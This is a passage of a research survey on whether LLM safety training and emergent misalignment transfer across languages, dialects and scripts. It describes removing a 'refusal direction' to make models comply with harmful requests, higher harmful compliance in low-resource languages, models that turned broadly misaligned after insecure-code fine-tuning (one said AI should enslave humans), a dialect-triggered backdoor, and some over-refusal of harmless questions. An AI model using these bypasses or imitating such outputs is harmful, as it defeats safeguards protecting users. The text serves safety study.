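The paper concludes that safety training in English alone is not enough. The 70B model's results support this, since it still fulfilled 13.5% of harmful requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian after English-only training. The 8B model's results do not, because it was safer in the lower-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve languages. The twelve-language training set was also twelve times larger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

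After English-only safety training, compliance with harmful requests in the lower-resource languages fell by 94% in the 8B model and by 87% in the 70B model. For judging what the models learned, the size of this drop matters more than the compliance that remained. The proxy goal "refuse harmful requests in English and fulfil the rest" fits the training data perfectly, but a model that had learned it would have gone on fulfilling well over half of the harmful requests in the other languages.

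Some of that transfer may have been recovery, since Meta had already trained both models to refuse, and removing that tendency may have left much of the underlying mechanism intact. But recovery can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's original 8B model fulfilled 34.6% of the Latvian requests and the English-only version fulfilled 6.2%. Every training request was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so the models could also have fit the data by learning to refuse everything. They kept their scores on a general-knowledge test and could still do short, harmless writing tasks, which rules out blanket refusal. However, neither test would detect a tendency to refuse harmless questions about alarming subjects.

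Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Transfer was asymmetric. After training in Latvian, the model fulfilled 8% of harmful requests in Latvian and 35% in English. Training in English protected Latvian and six other languages better than training in the language itself did. The paper reports better transfer between related languages. The Spanish-trained model, for example, fulfilled 1.9% of requests in Portuguese and 23.8% in Latvian. But the French-trained model fulfilled 13.4% in Italian, a close relative of French, and 1.9% in Slovak.

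The researchers also measured language consistency, the share of replies in the language of the request. After English-only training, it fell by nearly 40% in the 8B model for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the finished models they tested, nearly always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful help, so the low compliance rates remain valid. But a user who can't read English learns nothing from it, and repeating the same sentence suggests a fixed response to a trigger more than a considered judgement.

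### Training against toxicity

An older experiment found broader transfer. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English passages. They then gave the models prompts likely to elicit toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from between 49% and 64% to between 15% and 23%. The researchers suspect that the drop was smaller in the larger models because their training adjusted under 2% of the parameters.

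They also traced the transfer to certain neurons, the individual units of the network, that were active on toxic openings in many languages and made toxic words in many languages more likely. Training in English made these neurons less active, which suppressed toxic words in the other languages too. Transfer was strongest for languages in which a model could match English sentences with their translations. In mGPT, it was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech.

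This success is compatible with the failures of refusal in Zulu or Yoruba, because all 17 languages had a moderate or large amount of training text. The task was also easier in one respect, because a model can avoid abusive words without working out what a user intends. Training made the text slightly less fluent, but one of the BLOOM models kept its scores on general tests in four languages, so the drop in toxicity did not come from a general loss of ability. The experiment shows that a trained disposition can spread well beyond its training language when a model uses the same internal units for many languages.

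### The refusal direction

Researchers have looked for a similar shared mechanism behind refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. This refusal direction is a pattern of change across the many numbers that represent a prompt at a given layer, or stage of processing. Wang and colleagues used the same method to find it:

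1. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and recorded the activations at each layer, at the last few positions before the reply.
2. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other: *d* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless).
3. They removed each candidate *d* in turn and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most.

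They measured refusal by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", compared with any other word.

Two interventions then test whether the direction causes refusal or merely accompanies it. To remove it, researchers subtract from each activation vector *x* the part that lies along *d*. If *u* is *d* scaled to length 1, the new vector is

*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*)*u*.

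They remove the direction at every layer. To add it, they replace *x* with *x* + α*d* at a single layer, where α sets the strength. The 2024 paper found that removing the direction makes a model fulfil harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, so the direction has a causal role in refusal.

The direction does not necessarily represent harm. Harmful and harmless requests differ in whether the model detects danger and in whether it is about to refuse, and the subtraction captures both differences. Wang and colleagues describe refusal as a step that depends on the model first recognizing harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) disputes that one direction is the whole mechanism.

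### Is the direction the same in every language?

Wang and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models answered in other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages where the models normally refused. Adding the English direction to Google's Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction is universal among "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably.

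If the mechanism is shared, some other part of the process must fail in the languages where models comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English, and that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the two clusters. Llama-3.1-8B's cluster separation score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Poor separation may contribute to the failures, but this score does not predict where they occur.

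Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated it with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

High starting rates make the effect of an intervention hard to see. Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian and only 7 in Tajik, but in Tajik it could not have risen by more than 8. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling effect by dividing the change by the largest rise possible:

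Δ = (*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before).

For the English direction in Tajik, the formula gives (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) ≈ 0.89, so the intervention closed 89% of the remaining gap. A value of 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the model complied less than before. The table applies the formula to some of Ivanova's results.

| Source of the direction | Language of the requests | Compliance before | Compliance after removal | Δ |
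|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| English | Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | English | 4.9% | 93.2% | 0.93 |
| Belarusian | Bashkir | 87.9% | 89.5% | 0.13 |
| Tajik | English | 4.9% | 33.2% | 0.30 |
| Tajik | Belarusian | 24.7% | 71.9% | 0.63 |
| Tajik | Tajik | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.00 |
| Bashkir | English | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.01 |
| Bashkir | Bashkir | 87.9% | 72.2% | −1.30 |

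Transfer is clearly asymmetric. The English direction controls refusal in Tajik, but the Tajik direction has much less effect in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. This conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction closed 63% of the gap in Belarusian.

But the correction magnifies small fluctuations when compliance starts at 92%, because it divides by the remaining 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for Tajik compliance after removing the Tajik direction runs from 89.9% to 94.1%, which puts Δ between about −0.26 and 0.26 even if the starting rate is exact.

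The weak directions may also be a result of the method. It contrasts requests that the model refuses with requests that it doesn't, and the model rarely refused anything in Tajik. Ivanova may also have used the wrong layer. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one, but the two were more alike several layers later. For Tajik, the closest match came at an earlier layer. A signal related to refusal therefore seems to exist in both languages, but not at the layer Ivanova used.

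That may help reconcile two other findings. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns that accompany safe behaviour in English, though its evidence is correlational. But Aziz and colleagues found usable information about harm in models' activations even in those languages. Both results could hold if the information is present but weaker than in English, or at a different layer from the one that matters in English.

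### Strengthening the parts that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined connections between neurons instead of a single direction. They identified neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one altered the other. Some of these links, which they call safety pathways, appeared in both English and another language.

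To test whether refusal depended on the shared pathways, researchers replaced the activity of their neurons with its average on harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised compliance with harmful requests in one translated set from 31% to 53%. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left it at 31%. The shared pathways therefore support refusal in other languages as well as English.

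The researchers next trained only the parameters in the English pathways, less than 1% of the total, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. Llama's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 24.4% to 1.0% across five languages, and in Swahili from 48.6% to 1.4%. In a more informative test, they left one language out of training at a time. Gemma-2-9B's average compliance in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on the harder of two sets of requests, although in Bengali it fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

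Whether training the same pathways on English examples alone is enough seems to depend on the model, as it did for Krasnodębska and colleagues. On the harder set, Gemma complied with 3.9% of requests after English-only training and 2.3% when the training included translations. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 23.4% and 8.3%.

A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so Miao and colleagues also tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. Miao and colleagues describe the rates as comparable to those of the original models, which understates the change in Qwen. All three models refused less than 1% of multilingual general-knowledge questions.

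### When harmless training weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unevenly. Developers often fine-tune a finished model on harmless data, for instance to improve its Hindi, and earlier research had shown that this can weaken the effects of safety training in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the effect depends on the language of the data. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples with the help of a language model and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each version and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the fine-tuning language.

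The effects varied in direction as well as size. Gemma-3-4B barely changed after fine-tuning in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it fulfilled about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Versions fine-tuned in languages other than English generally became safer when tested in English, so a developer who checked this model only in English would have missed the increase in Portuguese. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests from 30% to 72% in English and from 18% to 60% in Portuguese. A gentler training setting still raised the Portuguese rate to 43%.

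Compliance with harmful requests fell in some models. In Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi fine-tuning reduced it from 83% to 37% in English and from 42% to 5% in Hindi. This model also fulfilled fewer harmless requests than before, so it had probably become less capable rather than more cautious.

Changes in general ability do not explain the overall pattern. Hawkins and colleagues compared harmful compliance with scores on a short general-knowledge test and found a different relationship in almost every model. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled, while it fulfilled harmless ones about as often as before. However, its knowledge scores and harmful compliance tended to rise together, so some of the increase may reflect improved ability. The Irish results are also hard to interpret, because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared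 with no more than 2% in any other language.

The examples contained nothing about harm, so they did not demonstrate a new rule about which requests to refuse. More likely, fine-tuning disrupted the models' existing tendency to refuse, and the strength of that tendency in one language is partly independent of its strength in another. Internal measurements also support this explanation. English fine-tuning moved the boundary between harmful and harmless requests furthest in five of the six models, but often changed their compliance in English the least.

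### A proxy goal or a weak habit?

A failure to refuse counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model understood the request. A model's confusion can distort the results in either direction, depending on what researchers count. Yong and colleagues counted harmful answers, so GPT-4's confused replies in Hmong made it look safer. Ivanova counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, so confused replies in Tajik would make Qwen look more dangerous than it was. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24% and also a stricter measure, attack success, at 16%.

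Harmless requests provide a control. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in African languages, found no clear difference between English and the African languages in how often models answered or refused them. However, the models gave more off-topic or incoherent replies in the African languages. This suggests poorer comprehension, as do the failed answers Nawal and colleagues found in Igbo and Swahili.

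The gap remains after these checks in several studies. When Yong and colleagues translated GPT-4's harmful answers back into English, many were coherent and on topic, so the model had understood the requests. Aziz and colleagues found that models which answered harmful requests in low-resource languages also answered harmless ones, so the fall in refusals was not part of a general breakdown. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested identified the aim of most Swahili requests but still refused too few. The rates for Bashkir and Tajik are less certain because Ivanova did not test comprehension separately.

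In the remaining cases, the models meet the first two conditions in Shah and colleagues' definition: they can do what the intended goal requires, but they don't do it. The evidence is weakest for the third condition, that their behaviour fits some other goal. A model with the goal "refuse harmful requests only in well-resourced languages" would refuse almost none in other languages. The models that Aziz and colleagues tested still refused 44% in low-resource languages and 79% in languages with a moderate amount of text. One would expect this gradual decline if refusal were a habit whose trigger becomes less reliable as a language becomes less familiar.

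The interventions support that reading. In Ivanova's experiment, adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the refusal mechanism can work in both languages when something activates it. A goal such as "help unless the sign of danger is strong enough" could still describe the behaviour, but it is flexible enough to fit almost any partial failure.

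The averages could also mask a narrower proxy, such as a rule based on a few familiar danger words or certain topics. None of these experiments included a cue-conflict test, so none directly tested whether the models had learned to refuse based on language or on harm.

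## Does bad behaviour learned in one language or dialect spread to others?

Safety training in one language often carries over to others, though incompletely. The effects of harmful training can spread too. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, begins to misbehave on unrelated topics. Researchers can also use this to study transfer, by introducing the bad behaviour in one language or dialect and then testing for it in others.

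### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers discovered the effect by accident and first reported it in 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment by code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. Its answers to ordinary questions also changed. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one, it suggested that a user who was tired of their husband consider a hitman.

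Betley and colleagues measured the change with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and again for coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

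In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to fulfil harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, while the other models complied but showed no similar misbehaviour elsewhere. The refusal tests that researchers use to compare languages could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

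Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and does not seem to serve any goal. It would therefore fail the third condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires behaviour that fits some other goal. Emergent misalignment is better evidence of how widely a trained disposition spreads than of what goal a model pursues.

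### How robust is the effect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found a smaller effect. The table compares the paper's two fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Test | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to the eight questions | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 63.5% | 83.0% |
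| Refusal of harmful requests | 98.1% | 99.0% |

They point out that Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions because the answers were interesting. The original rate was 20% on those questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and compared versions trained on insecure and secure code. Most models had two training runs with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in one run, and the rest showed no significant effect.

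Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, although this pattern may depend on the few largest ones. Misalignment also appeared late in training: affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, so stopping early often prevented it.

The subject of the training data also matters. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, but this is weaker evidence of broad spread because the test sentences also concerned harm and safety. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced a widely used set of bad medical advice, shows why researchers favour such data. It reports small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters,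 which makes it practical to study in small multilingual systems.

Other researchers have questioned how to interpret such rates. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, they no longer saw most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had reported after a little good training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that rates depend on the questions, judge and thresholds chosen, and can reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

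These problems are worse when researchers compare languages. A judge that scores English reliably may score Hausa less reliably, and training may damage a model's fluency more in one language than in another.

### From English to other languages

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, directly tested transfer between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages they tested (English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba), but to different degrees.

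Like the results of English-only refusal training, this spread is evidence that models do not learn a rule that applies only in English. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests a possible reason. It found that models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. That result is about spread across subjects, and may not hold across languages.

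The Tiny Aya experiment also found signs of a shared misalignment direction, a pattern in the model's activations comparable to the refusal direction. Transfer was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with this direction. This could explain the uneven spread, but overlap may also reflect how well a model knows a language. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove the direction and check whether misalignment falls in every language, as they have done with refusal.

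Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment relies on similar mechanisms in different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the behaviour to attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Three of the five most influential head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

But a direction found after one kind of training may not apply to another kind. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

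Li and colleagues then intervened on the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. This is evidence against a single direction that governs misalignment after every kind of training, but languages could still share a direction when the harmful training is the same, as with Tiny Aya.

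Weak transfer to a low-resource language can also be a capability failure. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that a model with no additional safety training scored as very safe in Hausa because it could not write fluent Hausa. The Tiny Aya results in Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* raise the same problem. On harmful prompts that mixed languages, a simple safe-or-unsafe test would have rated the original model 96% safe, although it genuinely refused only 66% of the time.

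An invented example shows how fluency can distort a misalignment rate. Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent. Let *k* be the share of answers that are coherent and *p* the share of those that are misaligned. The rate among all answers is then

*M* = *kp*.

Suppose 40% of the model's coherent answers are bad in both English and Hausa (*p*), but 99% of its answers are coherent in English and only 50% in Hausa (*k*). The measured rate of bad answers is then about 40% in English and 20% in Hausa, and the difference comes entirely from coherence. Dividing the measured rate by *k* recovers *p*, although the selection problem that affects corrections for comprehension applies here too.

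Fine-tuning itself is another possible cause of differences, as Hawkins and colleagues' experiments with harmless data showed. A good control would therefore be a second model trained on harmless English text of the same length and format. For each language *l*, the effect of the harmful content would be

*D*(*l*) = *M*(harmful training, *l*) − *M*(harmless training, *l*).

Schreiber and Goldstein make the same kind of comparison in English when they subtract the results of secure-code training.

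The languages in the Tiny Aya experiment also help test whether script affects how misalignment transfers. Speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu can understand each other but normally write in different scripts. Hindi and Marathi are more distinct but share a script. If misalignment transferred similarly to Hindi and Urdu but differently to Marathi, script would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

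### Misalignment in an unfamiliar dialect

Changing the dialect instead of the language reduces the comprehension problem, because a model fluent in Standard American English can usually understand a short question in African American English. In December 2025, a researcher used this shift in three small experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. A language model rewrote Standard American English questions in African American English. The researcher sampled ten answers to each version, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned they were.

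The original Qwen model scored nearly the same in both dialects. The researcher took this as evidence that the model did not adjust its behaviour to dialect, but the test was unlikely to detect such an adjustment because the questions were mostly harmless, and an ordinary model rarely gives misaligned answers to them however they are worded. The result is still a useful baseline, because it means the rewording of the questions is unlikely to explain large differences found later.

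Next, the researcher tested a version of Qwen already fine-tuned on bad medical advice in Standard American English. On most questions, its answers were better aligned when the user wrote in African American English. The exceptions included the questions about ruling the world and about an unwanted husband. All the answers passed the coherence threshold, so incoherence does not explain the difference.

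The researcher concluded that misalignment was narrower than expected and that the model seemed to have learned to respond to dialect. If so, this would be a mild form of conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. But the evidence is weak because the experiment covered only a few questions and one model family, and in ten samples, a model that misbehaves 40% of the time could easily do so from one to seven times.

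Changes of wording can also have large effects. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the eight standard questions, making 200 versions of each, and sampled 30 answers per version. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, average harm scores for versions of the same question had a spread of 51.5 points out of 100. Paraphrasing also changed the scores. To attribute a difference to dialect, a researcher would therefore have to show that it is larger than the differences among several Standard American English paraphrases.

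Another explanation is that questions in African American English are less like the training examples. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real users, measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activations, and grouped prompts at similar distances. More distant groups drew less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

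This pattern fits the dialect result but does not establish its cause. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question without changing its meaning, distance barely predicted the change in harm score (correlations from −0.23 to 0.07). A measure fitted to the fine-tuned models' harm scores on other prompts predicted the change better (correlations from 0.33 to 0.42). Dialect could therefore have a predictable effect even if distance alone does not explain it.

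The type of task also affects how bad behaviour spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on bad examples from 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance and sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same topic. For instance, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine would tend to tutor badly in finance too.

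Askin and colleagues also found more misalignment on prompts that left room for a harmful but coherent reply. A request for advice about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. If rewriting a question in another dialect makes it slightly more open-ended, that alone may change the model's score.

### Dialect as a deliberate trigger

The third Qwen experiment made the user's dialect a reliable signal of whether the reply would give good or bad advice. The researcher assembled about 7,000 medical examples. In half, the user wrote in African American English and the reply gave bad advice. In the other half, the user wrote in Standard American English and the reply gave good advice. The bad replies were also in Standard American English, so the model did not have to learn to write in a different dialect.

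After this training, answers to every test question were less aligned when the user wrote in African American English, though a few questions in Standard American English also drew misaligned answers. The link between dialect and bad behaviour spread beyond medicine, the subject of the training data, to test questions on other topics.

The result resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Betley and colleagues had already trained models that became misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. The Qwen experiment suggests that a looser pattern of grammar and spelling can also act as a trigger. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the training questions and GPT-5.1 rewrote the test questions, so Qwen was not responding only to one rewriter's habits, which supports this interpretation. But both rewriters may have exaggerated the same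 familiar features, and neither necessarily wrote like a native speaker.

The training data taught the model to give bad advice to people who wrote in African American English, so this is not goal misgeneralization. No rule that ignored dialect could have fitted both halves of the data. The experiment shows that a model can use dialect as a cue when its training requires it. It does not show whether a model would rely on dialect when another feature of the data explained the answers equally well.

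### What a dialect suggests about the writer

A model that responds differently to African American English may be reacting to unfamiliar wording, to an assumption about the user's race or class, or to both.

The 2024 matched-guise study of dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues showed how strong these assumptions can be. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when prompts mentioned race, but their associations were negative when only the dialect suggested it. This gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback.

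Developers presumably wanted models to treat people equally, but a model could satisfy much of the same feedback by learning only to avoid negative statements when someone mentions race. Such a model would behave well when race was explicit and poorly when it was implicit. The same pattern could also arise without any such rule, if feedback suppressed prejudice in familiar contexts but left associations from pretraining unchanged elsewhere.

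More recent evidence complicates the proxy explanation. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that telling a model the name of the dialect increased its bias. If the model suppressed prejudice whenever a group was explicit, we might expect naming the dialect to reduce bias, although naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race. The researchers also reduced the bias by, in effect, training directly for invariance: they trained models to give both dialect versions of a tweet the scores that the standard version received on its own.

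A dialect can signal prestige as well as race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* examined judgements about housing in four varieties of English and found bias related to both. Two of the varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, differ in prestige but come from the same country. Comparing only Standard American English and African American English cannot separate the two influences.

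Haq and Saldías compared dialect with stated identity. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short response to each. Some versions of the instruction described the user as Black, White or Singaporean. Others didn't describe the user and were written in African American English, Singaporean English or Standard American English.

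Gemma rarely refused outright, but it often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It evaded 630 times when the instruction described the user as Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in Standard American English with no description of the user. Haq and Saldías call the drop from 630 to 116 a "dialect jailbreak", but Gemma did not evade less in African American English than in Standard American English. It did evade less in Singaporean English, with 16 evasions.

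Much of the contrast seems to come from adding a personal description. The versions that described the user as White or Singaporean together produced 848 evasions, far more than any version without a description. Each dialect also appeared in only one instruction, which Haq and Saldías reused for every sentence opening. The responses, though numerous, are therefore weak evidence of how the model would react to the normal variation within a dialect.

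A similar comparison could help explain why the medically trained Qwen model behaved better in African American English. A researcher could ask each question in that dialect, in Standard American English, and in Standard American English with a statement that the user is African American. If the dialect and the statement each improved the model's behaviour, that would suggest the model was responding to who it took the user to be. If only the dialect did, unfamiliar wording would be a more likely cause. The researcher would also need a version with a neutral personal description, because Gemma's evasions suggest that any description can change how a model responds.

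## Can scripts, encodings and artificial dialects provide shifts of measured size?

A real dialect differs from the standard language in grammar, vocabulary and spelling, and it also suggests things about the writer. If a model treats the two differently, researchers struggle to tell which difference mattered. A change of script, an encoding or a dialect generated by rules can alter one feature by a chosen amount. Researchers can then increase the change in steps and plot the model's behavior against its size, which gives a dose-response curve.

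Let *d* be the size of the shift, *u*(*d*) the share of harmful requests that the model understands, and *R*(*d*) the share that it refuses. If the model refuses only requests it understands, and refusal depends on meaning alone, the ratio *R*(*d*)/*u*(*d*) should stay constant as *d* grows. If the model has learned to refuse only text that closely resembles its training data, the ratio should drop sharply at a small *d*. A gradual decline would suggest that the model has a learned tendency to refuse that weakens as text becomes less familiar. Comparing English with Zulu gives only two points on this curve, an unknown distance apart.

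### Dialects made by rule

Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, developed a way to generate artificial relatives of a language. Their program has four settings, each between 0 and 1, which give the probability that it alters a particular unit of the language:

- **Sounds:** it swaps a letter, in the context of its neighbours, for one with a similar sound, such as *v* for *f*.
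- **Word endings:** it replaces common suffixes with similar-sounding ones.
- **Function words:** it changes the sounds of words such as "the" and "of".
- **Content words:** it replaces other words with invented ones that have plausible spellings.

Each change applies throughout the text, so the result is a consistent dialect rather than scattered typing errors. In an example from *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the Italian "accetta con riluttanza" ("accepts reluctantly") becomes "acceddu gen riluttanza".

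The 2024 study tested BLOOMZ, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on artificial relatives of seven languages. The model had to translate sentences into English, choose the right ending for a story, and judge whether one sentence followed from another. To compare these tasks, the researchers calculated how much of the model's above-chance performance it lost. If *b* is its score on the ordinary language, *s* its score on the dialect and *r* the score from guessing, the loss is

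(*b* − *s*) / (*b* − *r*).

On a three-option task, for example, guessing would score 33%, so a fall from 63% to 48% removes about half of the accuracy above chance.

On average, performance loss rose almost linearly as the researchers increased each setting. Altering every common suffix reduced the model's performance by 50% to 70%, so it could still infer a lot from word stems. Sound changes reduced performance more, and losing content words had a larger effect than losing function words. The average loss grew at about the same rate in all three tasks. This consistency could be useful in a test of values. If refusal fell much faster than performance on several unrelated tasks, poor comprehension would be a less likely explanation.

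The settings measure distance only within one kind of change, so altering half of the suffixes is not equivalent to altering half of the sounds. The effects of combined changes also follow no simple rule. In Hindi, adding suffix changes to vocabulary changes barely worsened translation, but on the story task the combined loss was larger than the sum of the two separate losses. Two dialects with identical settings can also differ in difficulty, depending on which words they alter, so Bafna and colleagues recommend averaging over several dialects. Their method leaves out changes in word order and shifts in the meaning of existing words.

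They also estimated the settings for real languages, such as Bhojpuri in relation to Hindi, by comparing matched words. Real languages generally followed the same trends as artificial ones. The model did better than expected on some, probably because it had seen some of their words in training. A newly generated dialect largely avoids that problem. It also has no speakers for a model to have learned stereotypes about, although a model might mistake it for a real dialect or poor spelling.

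*DialUp!* used the same settings to fine-tune translation systems on artificial dialects of six widely used languages, then tested them on 49 real relatives of those languages. It measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. On the languages that one system, M2M-100, had translated poorly, its average score rose by 4.1 points from 10.7. Training on random changes to letters and words added only 0.4 points. Training on plausible artificial dialects therefore helped with real ones that the fine-tuning had not covered. Safety training on a range of artificial dialects might likewise teach a model to refuse the same requests in any dialect, but this experiment measured only translation.

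### Separating script from language

Serbian allows an unusually clean change of script because, as *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes, people write it about equally often in Latin and Cyrillic letters. In most languages, one script is much more familiar to the model than the other. The study presented the same sentence to a model in both scripts, which produced two different sequences of tokens, the units into which a model divides text.

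Changing only the script of a text can greatly change which units are active inside a model. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked in four models for units that responded mainly to one language. They then converted text from its usual script to Latin letters without changing the wording. The overlap between the units active for the two versions was typically below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The units active for the converted text also had almost no overlap with those active for English. Shuffling the words of a sentence usually changed the active units less than changing its script did.

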